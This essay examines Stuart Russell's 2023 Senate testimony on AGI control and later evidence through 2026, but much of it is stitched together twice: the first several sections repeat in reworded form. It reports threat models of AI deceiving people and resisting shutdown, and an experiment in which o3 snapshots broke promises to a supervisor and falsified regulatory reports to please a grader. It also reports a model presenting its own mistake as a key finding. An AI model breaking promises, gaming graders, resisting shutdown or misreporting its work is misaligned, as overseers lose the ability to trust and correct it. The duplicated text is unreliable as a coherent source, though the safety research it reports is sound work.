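# Stuart Russell's July 2023 Senate testimony on AGI, unacceptable AI behaviour and proof of safety

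## The hearing of 25 July 2023 and Russell's argument about control

On 25 July 2023 Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on the regulation of artificial intelligence. He argued that researchers might soon build machines at least as capable as people, and that nobody knew how to keep control of them. He asked Congress for a new agency, rules that would take misbehaving AI systems off the market, and a compulsory "kill switch". He said the law should eventually require developers to prove that their AI is safe. The other two witnesses were Dario Amodei, who ran Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for helping to develop the neural networks that current AI uses.

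Russell studied physics at Oxford and received a doctorate from Stanford in 1986 before joining Berkeley, where he directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard university textbook. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, he described his research over the previous decade as work on the problem of control, or how people can permanently keep power over machines more capable than themselves. He had also advised the team that first drafted the European Union's AI Act.

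### What the senators wanted

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Blumenthal opened by saying that he meant to use the hearing to write "real laws, enforceable laws", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He already had in mind licences for companies doing high-risk development, testing by independent parties, limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare, and access to data for researchers. Both senators cited social media as the failure they did not want to repeat. Hawley complained that Congress had talked a great deal about the large technology companies but had advanced no meaningful legislation.

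Four days earlier, the White House had announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to "red-team" their models, meaning that testers inside and outside the company would try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft and publish reports on what their models could do. The promises about particular models applied only to future ones more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others already released. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

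Russell objected that the announcement listed several forms of unacceptable behaviour and committed the companies only to "give significant attention" to them. This is slightly unfair, because the phrase belongs to the promise on red-teaming, and the list beneath it (help with weapons, hacking ability, the use of tools, self-replication, bias) is of things for testers to look for, not forbidden conduct. But his complaint still holds, because the companies did not say what they would do if testers found that a model could copy itself, and nothing obliged them to hold such a model back. Blumenthal thought the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". Even a signatory, Amodei (2023), proposed in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that Congress make the tests mandatory and require models to pass them before release.

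### Machines that pursue objectives

Russell testified about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as machines that match or exceed human capabilities in every relevant dimension. He did not count consciousness among those dimensions. A chess program that beats a person does so because it plays better, whether or not it is conscious.

Russell's argument starts from how engineers define intelligence. Borrowing from philosophy and economics, they call a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. People supply the objectives, as when a programmer defines checkmate or a driver types in a destination, and the machine works out how to achieve them. Russell calls this the "standard model" of AI and sees the same approach in control theory, statistics and much of twentieth-century technology.

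Russell uses the term "King Midas problem" for AI systems that pursue fixed objectives their designers have misstated. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got exactly that, and could no longer eat. The problem is worse with more intelligent systems, which can forestall human interference, acquire resources and deceive people about what they are doing. These actions help with almost any objective, so they can arise without any programmer intending them. As a simple example, Bengio told the senators that a system may calculate that it cannot reach its goal if someone switches it off.

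Bengio (2023) argued in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that a machine clever enough to be dangerous could understand what its makers meant and still not do it. He compared the problem to contracts. No contract can cover every circumstance, so a contractor may understand the client's intention perfectly well but have no motive to deliver more than the wording requires. Bengio did not think designers could simply patch the wording as they went along, because people tend to discover a loophole only after something has exploited it, and with a very capable system the first exploitation might do irreparable harm.

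Russell also addressed the objection that software cannot act in the physical world. He said AI systems could already send email, buy goods and services (including synthetic DNA) and hire people to do whatever they could not do themselves.

Alan Turing, whom Russell called the founder of computer science, had raised the same worry in a lecture in Manchester in 1951. He said that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". Russell told the senators that humanity had treated this like an email from aliens announcing their arrival, and had sent back an out-of-office reply. The passage he quoted doesn't explain how machines would take control, but the King Midas problem describes one way it could happen.

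### The evidence from social media

Russell gave recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media, as a case in which a misstated objective had already done damage. Companies train them to maximise clicks or time spent on the platform. In the part of his written testimony on present risks, he says that theoretical analysis and simulations "suggest" that these systems succeed by manipulating users, gradually changing them into people whose choices are easier to predict. He adds, on the basis of "common sense", that people with extreme tastes are more predictable, so one would expect polarisation to follow.

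Some pages later in the same document, Russell drops this caution and writes that recommender systems "learn to manipulate humans and polarize societies". He said much the same in his spoken testimony. The spoken sentence is identical in the official record and in *AI Regulation*, the transcript published by his own centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, so it was not a transcription error.

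Russell's evidence shows how a badly chosen objective could lead recommender systems to manipulate people, but he could not know in 2023 whether this had happened on the scale he described. He said that outside researchers could not run the large experiments needed to test the hypothesis, because the companies would not give them access. He told Senator Amy Klobuchar that his group had spent three years negotiating access with one large platform, which then withdrew. His argument about more capable machines does not depend on whether recommender systems have already caused manipulation on that scale.

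### Goals learned by imitation

Large language models (LLMs) don't fit the standard model well, and Russell thought this made them worse. A language model is a statistical description of which sequences of words are likely. The simplest kind counts how often pairs of words occur, so it records that "happy birthday" is common in English and "happy under" is rare. Text generated from such counts barely resembles English. An LLM predicts the next word from far more context. Russell cited OpenAI's figure of about 3,000 preceding words for the version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5. That model is a network of 175 billion adjustable numbers trained on several hundred billion words.

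Two further stages turn this predictor into an assistant. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on many thousands of conversations between pairs of paid people, one asking questions and the other playing a polite and helpful machine. In the second, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's answers, the rankings are used to build a measure of quality, and the model is trained further to give answers that score well. This makes offensive or dangerous answers rarer but does not eliminate them.

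In the first and largest stage of training, the network learns to imitate human writing, and nobody specifies an objective for it to achieve in the world. But people write for reasons, such as winning an argument or an election, selling something, or persuading someone to marry them. Russell argued that a network that imitates their writing may also pick up their goals, in the form of "modes", much as a multilingual model learns to keep languages separate even though its training text mixes them. Something in a conversation activates a mode, and the model then tends to choose words that serve the corresponding goal. The modes can conflict, so the same model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

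His example was "Sydney", a pre-release version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had built into its Bing search engine. In February 2023 it produced pages of text telling Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. Roose tried changing the subject to garden rakes and programming languages, but the declarations kept coming back. Microsoft responded by limiting every conversation to five prompts.

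Russell interpreted this as a "marry me" goal that the conversation had triggered. The persistence is consistent with that, but also with the more mundane explanation that once a conversation contains several declarations of love, another becomes a likely continuation. The transcript doesn't show which explanation is right. Russell's wider point was that nothing else could show this either. He wrote that LLMs may be forming objectives of their own and that "we have no way to find out what they are". He again went further in person, telling the senators that LLMs "probably" absorbed human goals, where his written testimony said they "may absorb" them.

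### A different source of goals

Later work points to another stage of training, reinforcement learning, which developers now use much more than in 2023. In much of it, an automatic grader, such as a program that runs tests on code, scores the model's work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models, asked whether such training leads a model to pursue the grader's approval instead of what its developers intended. They call this tendency "reward-seeking". It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

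The researchers separated the two by changing what the model had learned about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on large collections of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that insisted on honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. They used documents rather than putting the information in the prompt because models often recognise such prompts as tests. As a precaution that bears directly on Russell's account, the documents never described how an AI model behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

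The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken at different points in a single run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. In the main test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could not finish its coding task without it. In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the team reports how often each snapshot broke the promise:

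| Snapshot of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot was already breaking the promise at close to the higher rate before it saw any documents. The experiment showed that it would mostly keep the promise once honesty appeared to be what earned a high score. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, gave the same pattern. Harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, also followed this pattern on average. On these choices, later snapshots leaned further towards the grader, while their leanings between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little.

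This is one training run of one model, tested mostly on short programming tasks, and we can't infer from it how the released o3 behaved. But it is better evidence about what a model pursues than the Sydney transcript, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and measured the effect. Imitation of human text may explain where the tendency started, since human writing is full of people trying to please examiners, but it cannot easily explain why the tendency grew during reinforcement learning. I would therefore call Russell's account incomplete rather than refuted.

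## The hearing of 25 July 2023 and Russell's argument about control

On 25 July 2023 Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, testified on the regulation of artificial intelligence before a subcommittee of the United States Senate. He argued that researchers might before long build machines at least as capable as people, and that nobody knew how to keep control of them. He asked Congress for a new agency, for rules that would take misbehaving AI systems off the market, and for a compulsory "kill switch". He said the law should eventually require developers to prove that their AI systems are safe. The other two witnesses were Dario Amodei, who ran Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for helping develop the neural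 networks on which current AI is based.

Russell studied physics at Oxford and completed a doctorate at Stanford in 1986 before joining Berkeley, where he directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard university textbook. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* describes his research over the previous decade as work on the problem of control, or how people can permanently keep power over machines more capable than themselves. He had also advised the team that first drafted the European Union's AI Act.

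### What the senators wanted

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Blumenthal opened by saying that he meant to use the hearing to write "real laws, enforceable laws", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He already had in mind licences for companies doing high-risk development, independent testing, limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare, and data access for researchers. Both senators cited social media as the failure they did not want to repeat. Hawley complained that Congress had talked a great deal about the large technology companies but had advanced no meaningful legislation.

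Four days earlier, the White House had announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to "red-team" their models, which means having testers inside and outside the company try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft and publish reports on what their models could do. Promises about particular models applied only to future models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

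Russell objected that the announcement listed several forms of unacceptable behaviour and committed the companies only to "give significant attention" to them. This is slightly unfair. The phrase comes from the promise on red-teaming, and the items under it (help with weapons, hacking ability, the use of tools, self-replication, bias) are things for testers to look for rather than a list of forbidden conduct. But his complaint still holds, because the companies did not say what they would do if testers found that a model could copy itself, and nothing obliged them to withhold such a model. Blumenthal thought the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". Amodei (2023), himself a signatory, proposed in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that Congress make the tests mandatory and require models to pass them before release.

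### Machines that pursue objectives

Russell testified about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as machines that match or exceed human capabilities in every relevant dimension. He did not count consciousness among those dimensions. A program that beats a person at chess wins because it is more competent, whether or not it is conscious.

Russell's argument starts from how engineers define intelligence. In a definition they borrowed from philosophy and economics, a machine is intelligent to the extent that people can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. People supply those objectives. For example, a programmer defines checkmate or a driver types in a destination, and the machine works out how to reach it. Russell calls this the "standard model" of AI and finds the same approach in control theory, statistics and much of twentieth-century technology.

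Russell uses the term "King Midas problem" for AI systems that pursue fixed objectives their designers have misstated. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got exactly that, and could no longer eat. The problem gets worse as systems become more capable, because a more intelligent system can prevent human interference, acquire resources and deceive people about what it is doing. These actions help with almost any objective, so they can arise without any programmer intending them. Bengio told the senators, for example, that a system may calculate that it cannot reach its goal if someone switches it off.

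In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) argued that a machine clever enough to be dangerous might understand what its makers meant and still not do it, because understanding an intention gives no motive to honour it. He compared the problem to a contract. No contract can spell out every circumstance, so a contractor may understand what the client intended and still deliver only what the wording requires. Bengio also did not think that designers could patch the wording as they went along, because people tend to fix a loophole only after something has exploited it, and with a very capable system the first exploit might do irreparable harm.

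Russell also responded to the objection that software cannot act physically. He said AI systems could already send email, buy goods and services (including synthetic DNA) and hire people to carry out physical tasks.

Russell quoted a lecture that Alan Turing, whom he called the founder of computer science, gave in Manchester in 1951. Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". Russell told the senators that humanity had treated this warning like an email from aliens announcing their arrival, and had sent back an out-of-office reply. The passage he quoted does not explain how machines would take control, but the King Midas problem provides a mechanism.

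### The evidence from social media

Russell's example of a misstated objective that had already done damage was recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media. Companies train them to maximise clicks or engagement. In discussing present risks in his written testimony, he says that theoretical analysis and simulations "suggest" that these systems succeed by manipulating users, gradually making their choices easier to predict. He adds, on the basis of "common sense", that people with extreme tastes are more predictable, so one would expect polarisation to follow.

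Some pages later in the same document, Russell drops this caution and writes that recommender systems "learn to manipulate humans and polarize societies". He said much the same aloud. The spoken sentence is identical in the official record and in *AI Regulation*, the transcript published by his own Center for Human-Compatible AI, so it was not a transcription error.

His evidence supports only the first version. He said that outside researchers could not run the large experiments needed to test the hypothesis because the companies would not give them access. He told Senator Amy Klobuchar that his group had spent three years negotiating access with one large platform, which then withdrew. Recommender systems therefore show how a badly chosen objective could produce manipulation, but Russell could not know in 2023 whether it had done so on the scale he described. His argument about more capable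 machines does not depend on whether it had.

### Goals learned by imitation

Large language models (LLMs) do not fit the standard model well, and Russell thought this made them worse. A language model is a statistical description of which sequences of words are likely. The simplest kind counts word pairs, such as "happy birthday", which is common in English, and "happy under", which is rare. Text generated from such counts barely resembles English. An LLM predicts the next word from far more context. ChatGPT 3.5 uses about 3,000 preceding words, and Russell described it as a network of 175 billion adjustable numbers trained on several hundred billion words.

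Two further stages turn this predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on many thousands of conversations between pairs of paid people, one asking questions and the other playing a polite and helpful machine. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's possible answers, and the developer uses the rankings to build a measure of quality and train the model to give answers that score well. This makes offensive or dangerous answers rarer but does not eliminate them.

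In the first and largest stage of training, the network learns to imitate human writing, and nobody specifies an objective for it to achieve in the world. But people write for a purpose, such as winning an argument or an election, selling something, or persuading someone to marry them. Russell argued that a network that imitates their writing may also pick up their purposes, in the form of "modes", much as a multilingual model learns to keep its languages separate even though the training text mixes them. Something in a conversation activates a mode, and the model then tends to choose words that serve the corresponding goal. The modes can conflict, so the same model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

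His example was "Sydney", a pre-release version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had built into its Bing search engine. In a conversation published in February 2023, it produced pages of text telling Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. Roose tried to change the subject to garden rakes and programming languages, but it kept returning to these declarations. Microsoft responded by limiting every conversation to five prompts.

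Russell took this for a "marry me" goal that the conversation had set off. The persistence is consistent with that, but also with the more mundane explanation that once a conversation contains several declarations of love, another becomes a likely continuation. The transcript isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and Russell's wider point was that nothing else would be either. He wrote that LLMs may be forming objectives of their own and that "we have no way to find out what they are". He was again more confident in person, telling the senators that LLMs "probably" absorbed human goals, where he had written that they "may absorb" them.

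### A different source of goals

Later work points to another stage of training, reinforcement learning, which developers now use much more than in 2023. In much of it, an automatic grader, such as a program that runs tests on code, scores the model's work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether such training leads a model to pursue a high score from the grader instead of what its developers intended, which they call "reward-seeking". The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

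The researchers separated the two by changing what the model had learned about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on large collections of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that insisted on honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. They did not put this information in the prompt because a capable model may recognise that as a test. The documents described what the grader and the leadership wanted but never how an AI model behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate, a precaution that bears directly on Russell's account.

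The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken at different points in a single run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. In the main test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could not finish its coding task without it. In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the team reports how often each snapshot broke the promise:

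| Snapshot of o3 | Trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Trained on documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot already broke the promise at close to the higher rate before the researchers gave it any documents. The experiment showed that it would mostly keep the promise once honesty appeared to be what earned a high score. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, gave the same pattern, and so on average did tests of harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. In the style tests, later snapshots favoured the grader's preference more strongly, while how much they favoured users, leadership or a fictional EU law over one another changed comparatively little.

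This is one training run of one model, tested mostly on short programming tasks, and the released o3 may have behaved differently. It is still better evidence about what a model pursues than the Sydney transcript, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and measured the effect. Imitation of human text may explain where the tendency started, since human writing is full of people trying to please examiners, but it cannot easily explain why the tendency grew during reinforcement learning. Russell's account therefore looks more incomplete than mistaken. The newer source of goals is closer to King Midas than to Sydney, because people wrote down an imperfect objective, the grader's score, and the model came to pursue it.

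His claim that nobody can find out a model's objectives is also too strong. Højmark and colleagues learned something about them from behaviour alone. They also cite Anthropic, which studied the internal activity of its model Claude Fable 5 and found distinct patterns for training environments that were easier or harder to cheat. Neither method comes close to listing a model's goals.

### What each witness asked for

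Near the end of the hearing, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things that Congress should do immediately. Russell wanted an agency, because AI might come to produce most of the country's economic output, and he wanted systems that showed unacceptable behaviour removed from the market. Bengio agreed and called for as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable. Earlier, Bengio had called for licences for developers of powerful systems, and for research on countermeasures in secure laboratories overseen by several governments. He estimated that good regulation could cut the chance of a rogue AI by perhaps a hundredfold, but did not explain how he reached that figure.

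Amodei asked for testing and auditing. His written testimony had suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement body, oversee them, but he told Hawley that he did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one did so, as long as it happened fast. He wanted speed because he saw a nearer danger than Russell did, expecting that within two or three years AI systems might be able to guide people through the missing steps in making biological weapons.

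The three agreed on much. Russell supported outside testing and licensing, and Amodei accepted, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, that regulators would need a way to recall a system when the tests had missed something. They differed over how to deal with gaps in the science. Amodei conceded that the science of testing was at an early stage and wanted the government to fund its improvement. Russell thought that nobody could yet write a rule that would identify exactly the systems that threatened human survival. He therefore proposed minimum rules about conduct, which he called necessary but not sufficient for safety, with a penalty heavy enough to make companies fund the missing science themselves. Bengio wanted the countermeasures because he expected some people to ignore the rules.

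## Russell's view of when AGI might arrive, and what has happened since

In his written testimony, Russell gave no date of his own for AGI. He said it was very difficult to predict when researchers would find the missing pieces, but he reported other people's estimates. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said he would not be surprised by something like AGI within the next decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, had once thought AGI was 30 to 50 years away or more, and now thought it was 5 to 20 years away. Russell added that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year believed AGI was much closer than they had previously estimated.

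Blumenthal told the witnesses that they all seemed to agree that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away", though none of them had said this. He may have been thinking of Amodei's forecast about biological weapons, since he turned immediately to viruses and toxic chemicals. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Amodei replied that truly autonomous models would take longer than the two to three years he had given for biological risks, though perhaps not much longer. Bengio said it could be a few years or a couple of decades. Russell did not comment on the date.

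In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, prepared for a Senate forum that December, Russell (2023) repeated Hassabis's estimate but called such claims hard to evaluate. He wrote that nobody understood how LLMs worked internally or had experience with a system trained on thousands of times more text than any person has read.

### What language models could not do

Russell thought that more data and computing power alone were unlikely to produce AGI. He believed that LLMs were probably part of the solution, but that three conceptual advances were still missing: a design that guarantees a system a consistent internal model of the world, a way to learn and make discoveries cumulatively, and a way to plan and manage activity over long periods. He also listed specific weaknesses of the LLMs of 2023, and progress on these has varied widely.

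**Memory.** In 2023, an LLM's memory was limited to its context window, the text it can process at once. Developers now run the model inside a harness, a program that can run tools, save notes to files and show those notes to the model later. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes the harness as the part that lets a model apply its knowledge. The saved notes give the system a kind of lasting memory, but the model has to reread them.

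Russell pointed out that an LLM passes its input through a fixed number of layers before producing output, so it could not think for longer about a harder question. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024, have largely removed this limit by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Each new word requires another pass through the layers, so a longer chain of steps means more computation.

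**Arithmetic.** LLMs could not reliably add multi-digit numbers, despite millions of examples in their training data. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems. OpenAI also said the model had earlier helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. A model that can do this can probably add multi-digit numbers reliably.

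**Large scientific projects.** Russell's most demanding example was LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves from over a billion light years away. People built it on hundreds of years of advances in physics, and he saw "not even the beginning of an idea" of how LLMs could do something similar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics. But AI has not yet done anything comparable to LIGO, which also required people to decide what was worth measuring, design and build an instrument, and keep improving it for decades.

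### The three missing advances

As evidence that LLMs lacked a consistent model of the world, Russell cited an exchange in which ChatGPT said that an elephant is bigger than a cat, and then that neither is bigger than the other. Current models do much better. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said GPT-6 Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That would be hard to do without some working model of each game. However, Russell wanted a design that guarantees consistency, and no test score can establish such a guarantee.

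Long-term planning has improved a great deal too. In 2023 the best-known attempt was Auto-GPT, a program that got GPT-4 to set itself tasks and carry them out. Amodei told the senators that such systems were "not particularly effective". METR, an organisation that tests AI models, now measures how long a skilled person would need for the longest tasks a model can complete. According to an Anthropic essay that 53AI reposted, METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, was at least 16 hours. This was near the limit of what METR could measure with its existing tasks.

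*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, written soon after that model's announcement, calculates that if task lengths doubled every month, by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks that take a person more than five years of full-time work. The author thought this pace unlikely, and results from the autumn suggest that it has not happened.

The most useful of those results come from Epoch AI, a research group that tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average. Meeting 100% would mean Epoch could hand over the task. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that needed judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit on answers too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs returned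 nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

In November, Hong (2026) tested six newer or competing models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model improved a lot in a few weeks. But in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. These weaknesses are close to what Russell meant by the lack of cumulative discovery. Of the advances he said were missing, this is the one for which his case still looks strongest.

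Epoch's results show that AGI has not arrived on Russell's definition, which requires a machine to match people in every relevant dimension. However, the newsletter Latent Space summarised the view of OpenAI's Greg Brockman at the launch of GPT-6 Astra as "AGI is here", and the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged" AGI.

### Did progress come from scale?

Russell's claim about scaling is harder to judge, because developers changed their methods while they increased scale. One way to separate the two is to look at pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next, so a lower number is better.

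Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compares this measure with an index of what finished models can do. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
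| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI tried to improve on GPT-4o mainly through a larger pretraining run, and the resulting model, GPT-4.5, gained 10 points. The reasoning model o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Consistent with this, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its own index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models.

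Kaplan concludes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. He says that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms.

Pretraining has also continued to yield gains, though Russell's remark that high-quality text was running low might have suggested otherwise. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models and found that loss on a fixed set of code had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. OpenAI plotted these losses against dates rather than computing power, so it is unclear from the trend how much of the improvement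 came from scale.

Better data may be part of the explanation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. These results may not apply to the largest models, because many new methods help little or not at all until a training run is very large, as *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains. The effects of scale and method therefore cannot be separated cleanly.

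Russell's claim that scale would probably not be enough by itself has held up fairly well. He was less right about the other ideas needed, which he thought existed largely outside deep learning. Much of the progress instead came from applying more reinforcement learning to LLMs. He partly anticipated this, as he told the senators that Google hoped to combine the two in its Gemini project.

AI may now be speeding up the search for new methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI's help with research. Outsiders cannot properly check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica reports that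 OpenAI's chief scientist expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

### The case for preparing early

Russell did not think Congress needed a forecast to act. He told the story of Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day. When asked on 11 September 1933 whether people might unlock the energy of the atom within 25 or 30 years, Rutherford replied that anyone who looked for power there was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, another physicist, saw the remark reported in *The Times* the following day, and came up with the idea of a nuclear chain reaction while out walking.

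This story is weak evidence, because other experts have been too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Physicists also had to discover fission before they could build a bomb, and the first nuclear explosion came in 1945, twelve years after Szilard had his idea. AI might give less warning, because developers can try a new training method on computers they already own.

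Russell's better argument is that preparing for AGI too early leaves people with time to spare, while preparing too late may mean they lose everything. Preparation is worthwhile if the chance that it prevents a disaster, multiplied by the loss the disaster would cause, is greater than what people give up to prepare. When that loss includes human extinction, the chance need not be large. The argument is weaker in treating what people give up as little more than wasted effort, because safety rules that delayed AGI would also delay its benefits, which Russell thought were enormous.

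He estimated their value at about $14 quadrillion, and told the senators it was "at least" that much. The figure assumes that AGI could raise everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living, which he equated with a tenfold increase in world output. A permanent yearly gain *G* has a present value of *G*/*r*, where *r* is the discount rate, the percentage of its value a dollar loses for each year of waiting.

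Russell does not state the discount rate in his testimony, so it has to be inferred. World output in 2023 was roughly $100 trillion, so a tenfold increase would add $900 trillion a year, which implies a rate of about 6.4%. He may instead have used 5% and an older output figure. The yearly gain would then be $700 trillion and the starting economy about $78 trillion, close to its size in the mid-2010s. At 10%, a yearly gain of $700 trillion would be worth only $7 quadrillion. All these calculations assume that the full benefit arrives immediately and lasts forever.

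At a 5% discount rate, delaying AGI by a year would cost about $670 trillion, or more than six years of world output at the 2023 level. That is less than 5% of the total benefit, so on these figures the delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of losing the whole benefit by about five percentage points. A smaller reduction would be enough if one also counted the possible loss of the existing economy and people's lives. A new agency with the power to recall unsafe systems would probably cause much less than a year's delay, though requiring proof of safety could cause much more.

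### If the effects spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and the slow process of people and organisations adopting those products and changing how they work. In slides with the same title, Narayanan stresses that tests of models do not show whether products are useful. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, Russell's $14 quadrillion is too high even if AGI arrives soon. Spreading the gain evenly over 40 years, at a 5% discount rate, would reduce its present value to about $6 quadrillion.

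Epoch's experience partly supports them, since models that score highly on benchmarks still produced work that its staff would have needed to revise or reject. But Hong and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the work, and expect people to hand over tasks once AI does them well enough. They had dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. An AI research group is likely to adopt AI faster than a hospital or a government department, so Epoch's experience does not establish how quickly others will follow.

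Slow adoption would give governments more time to deal with lost jobs and other economic effects. It would help much less with controlling AI, because a single system in one company's data centre could become dangerous before most of the economy was using it.

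## Unacceptable behaviours, recall and the kill switch, 2023 to 2026

Russell wanted rules that Congress could adopt before anyone knew how to build safe AGI. Since nobody could yet define the most dangerous systems, or even the "precursor" systems that might develop into them, he proposed starting with a short list of things that no AI system would be allowed to do.

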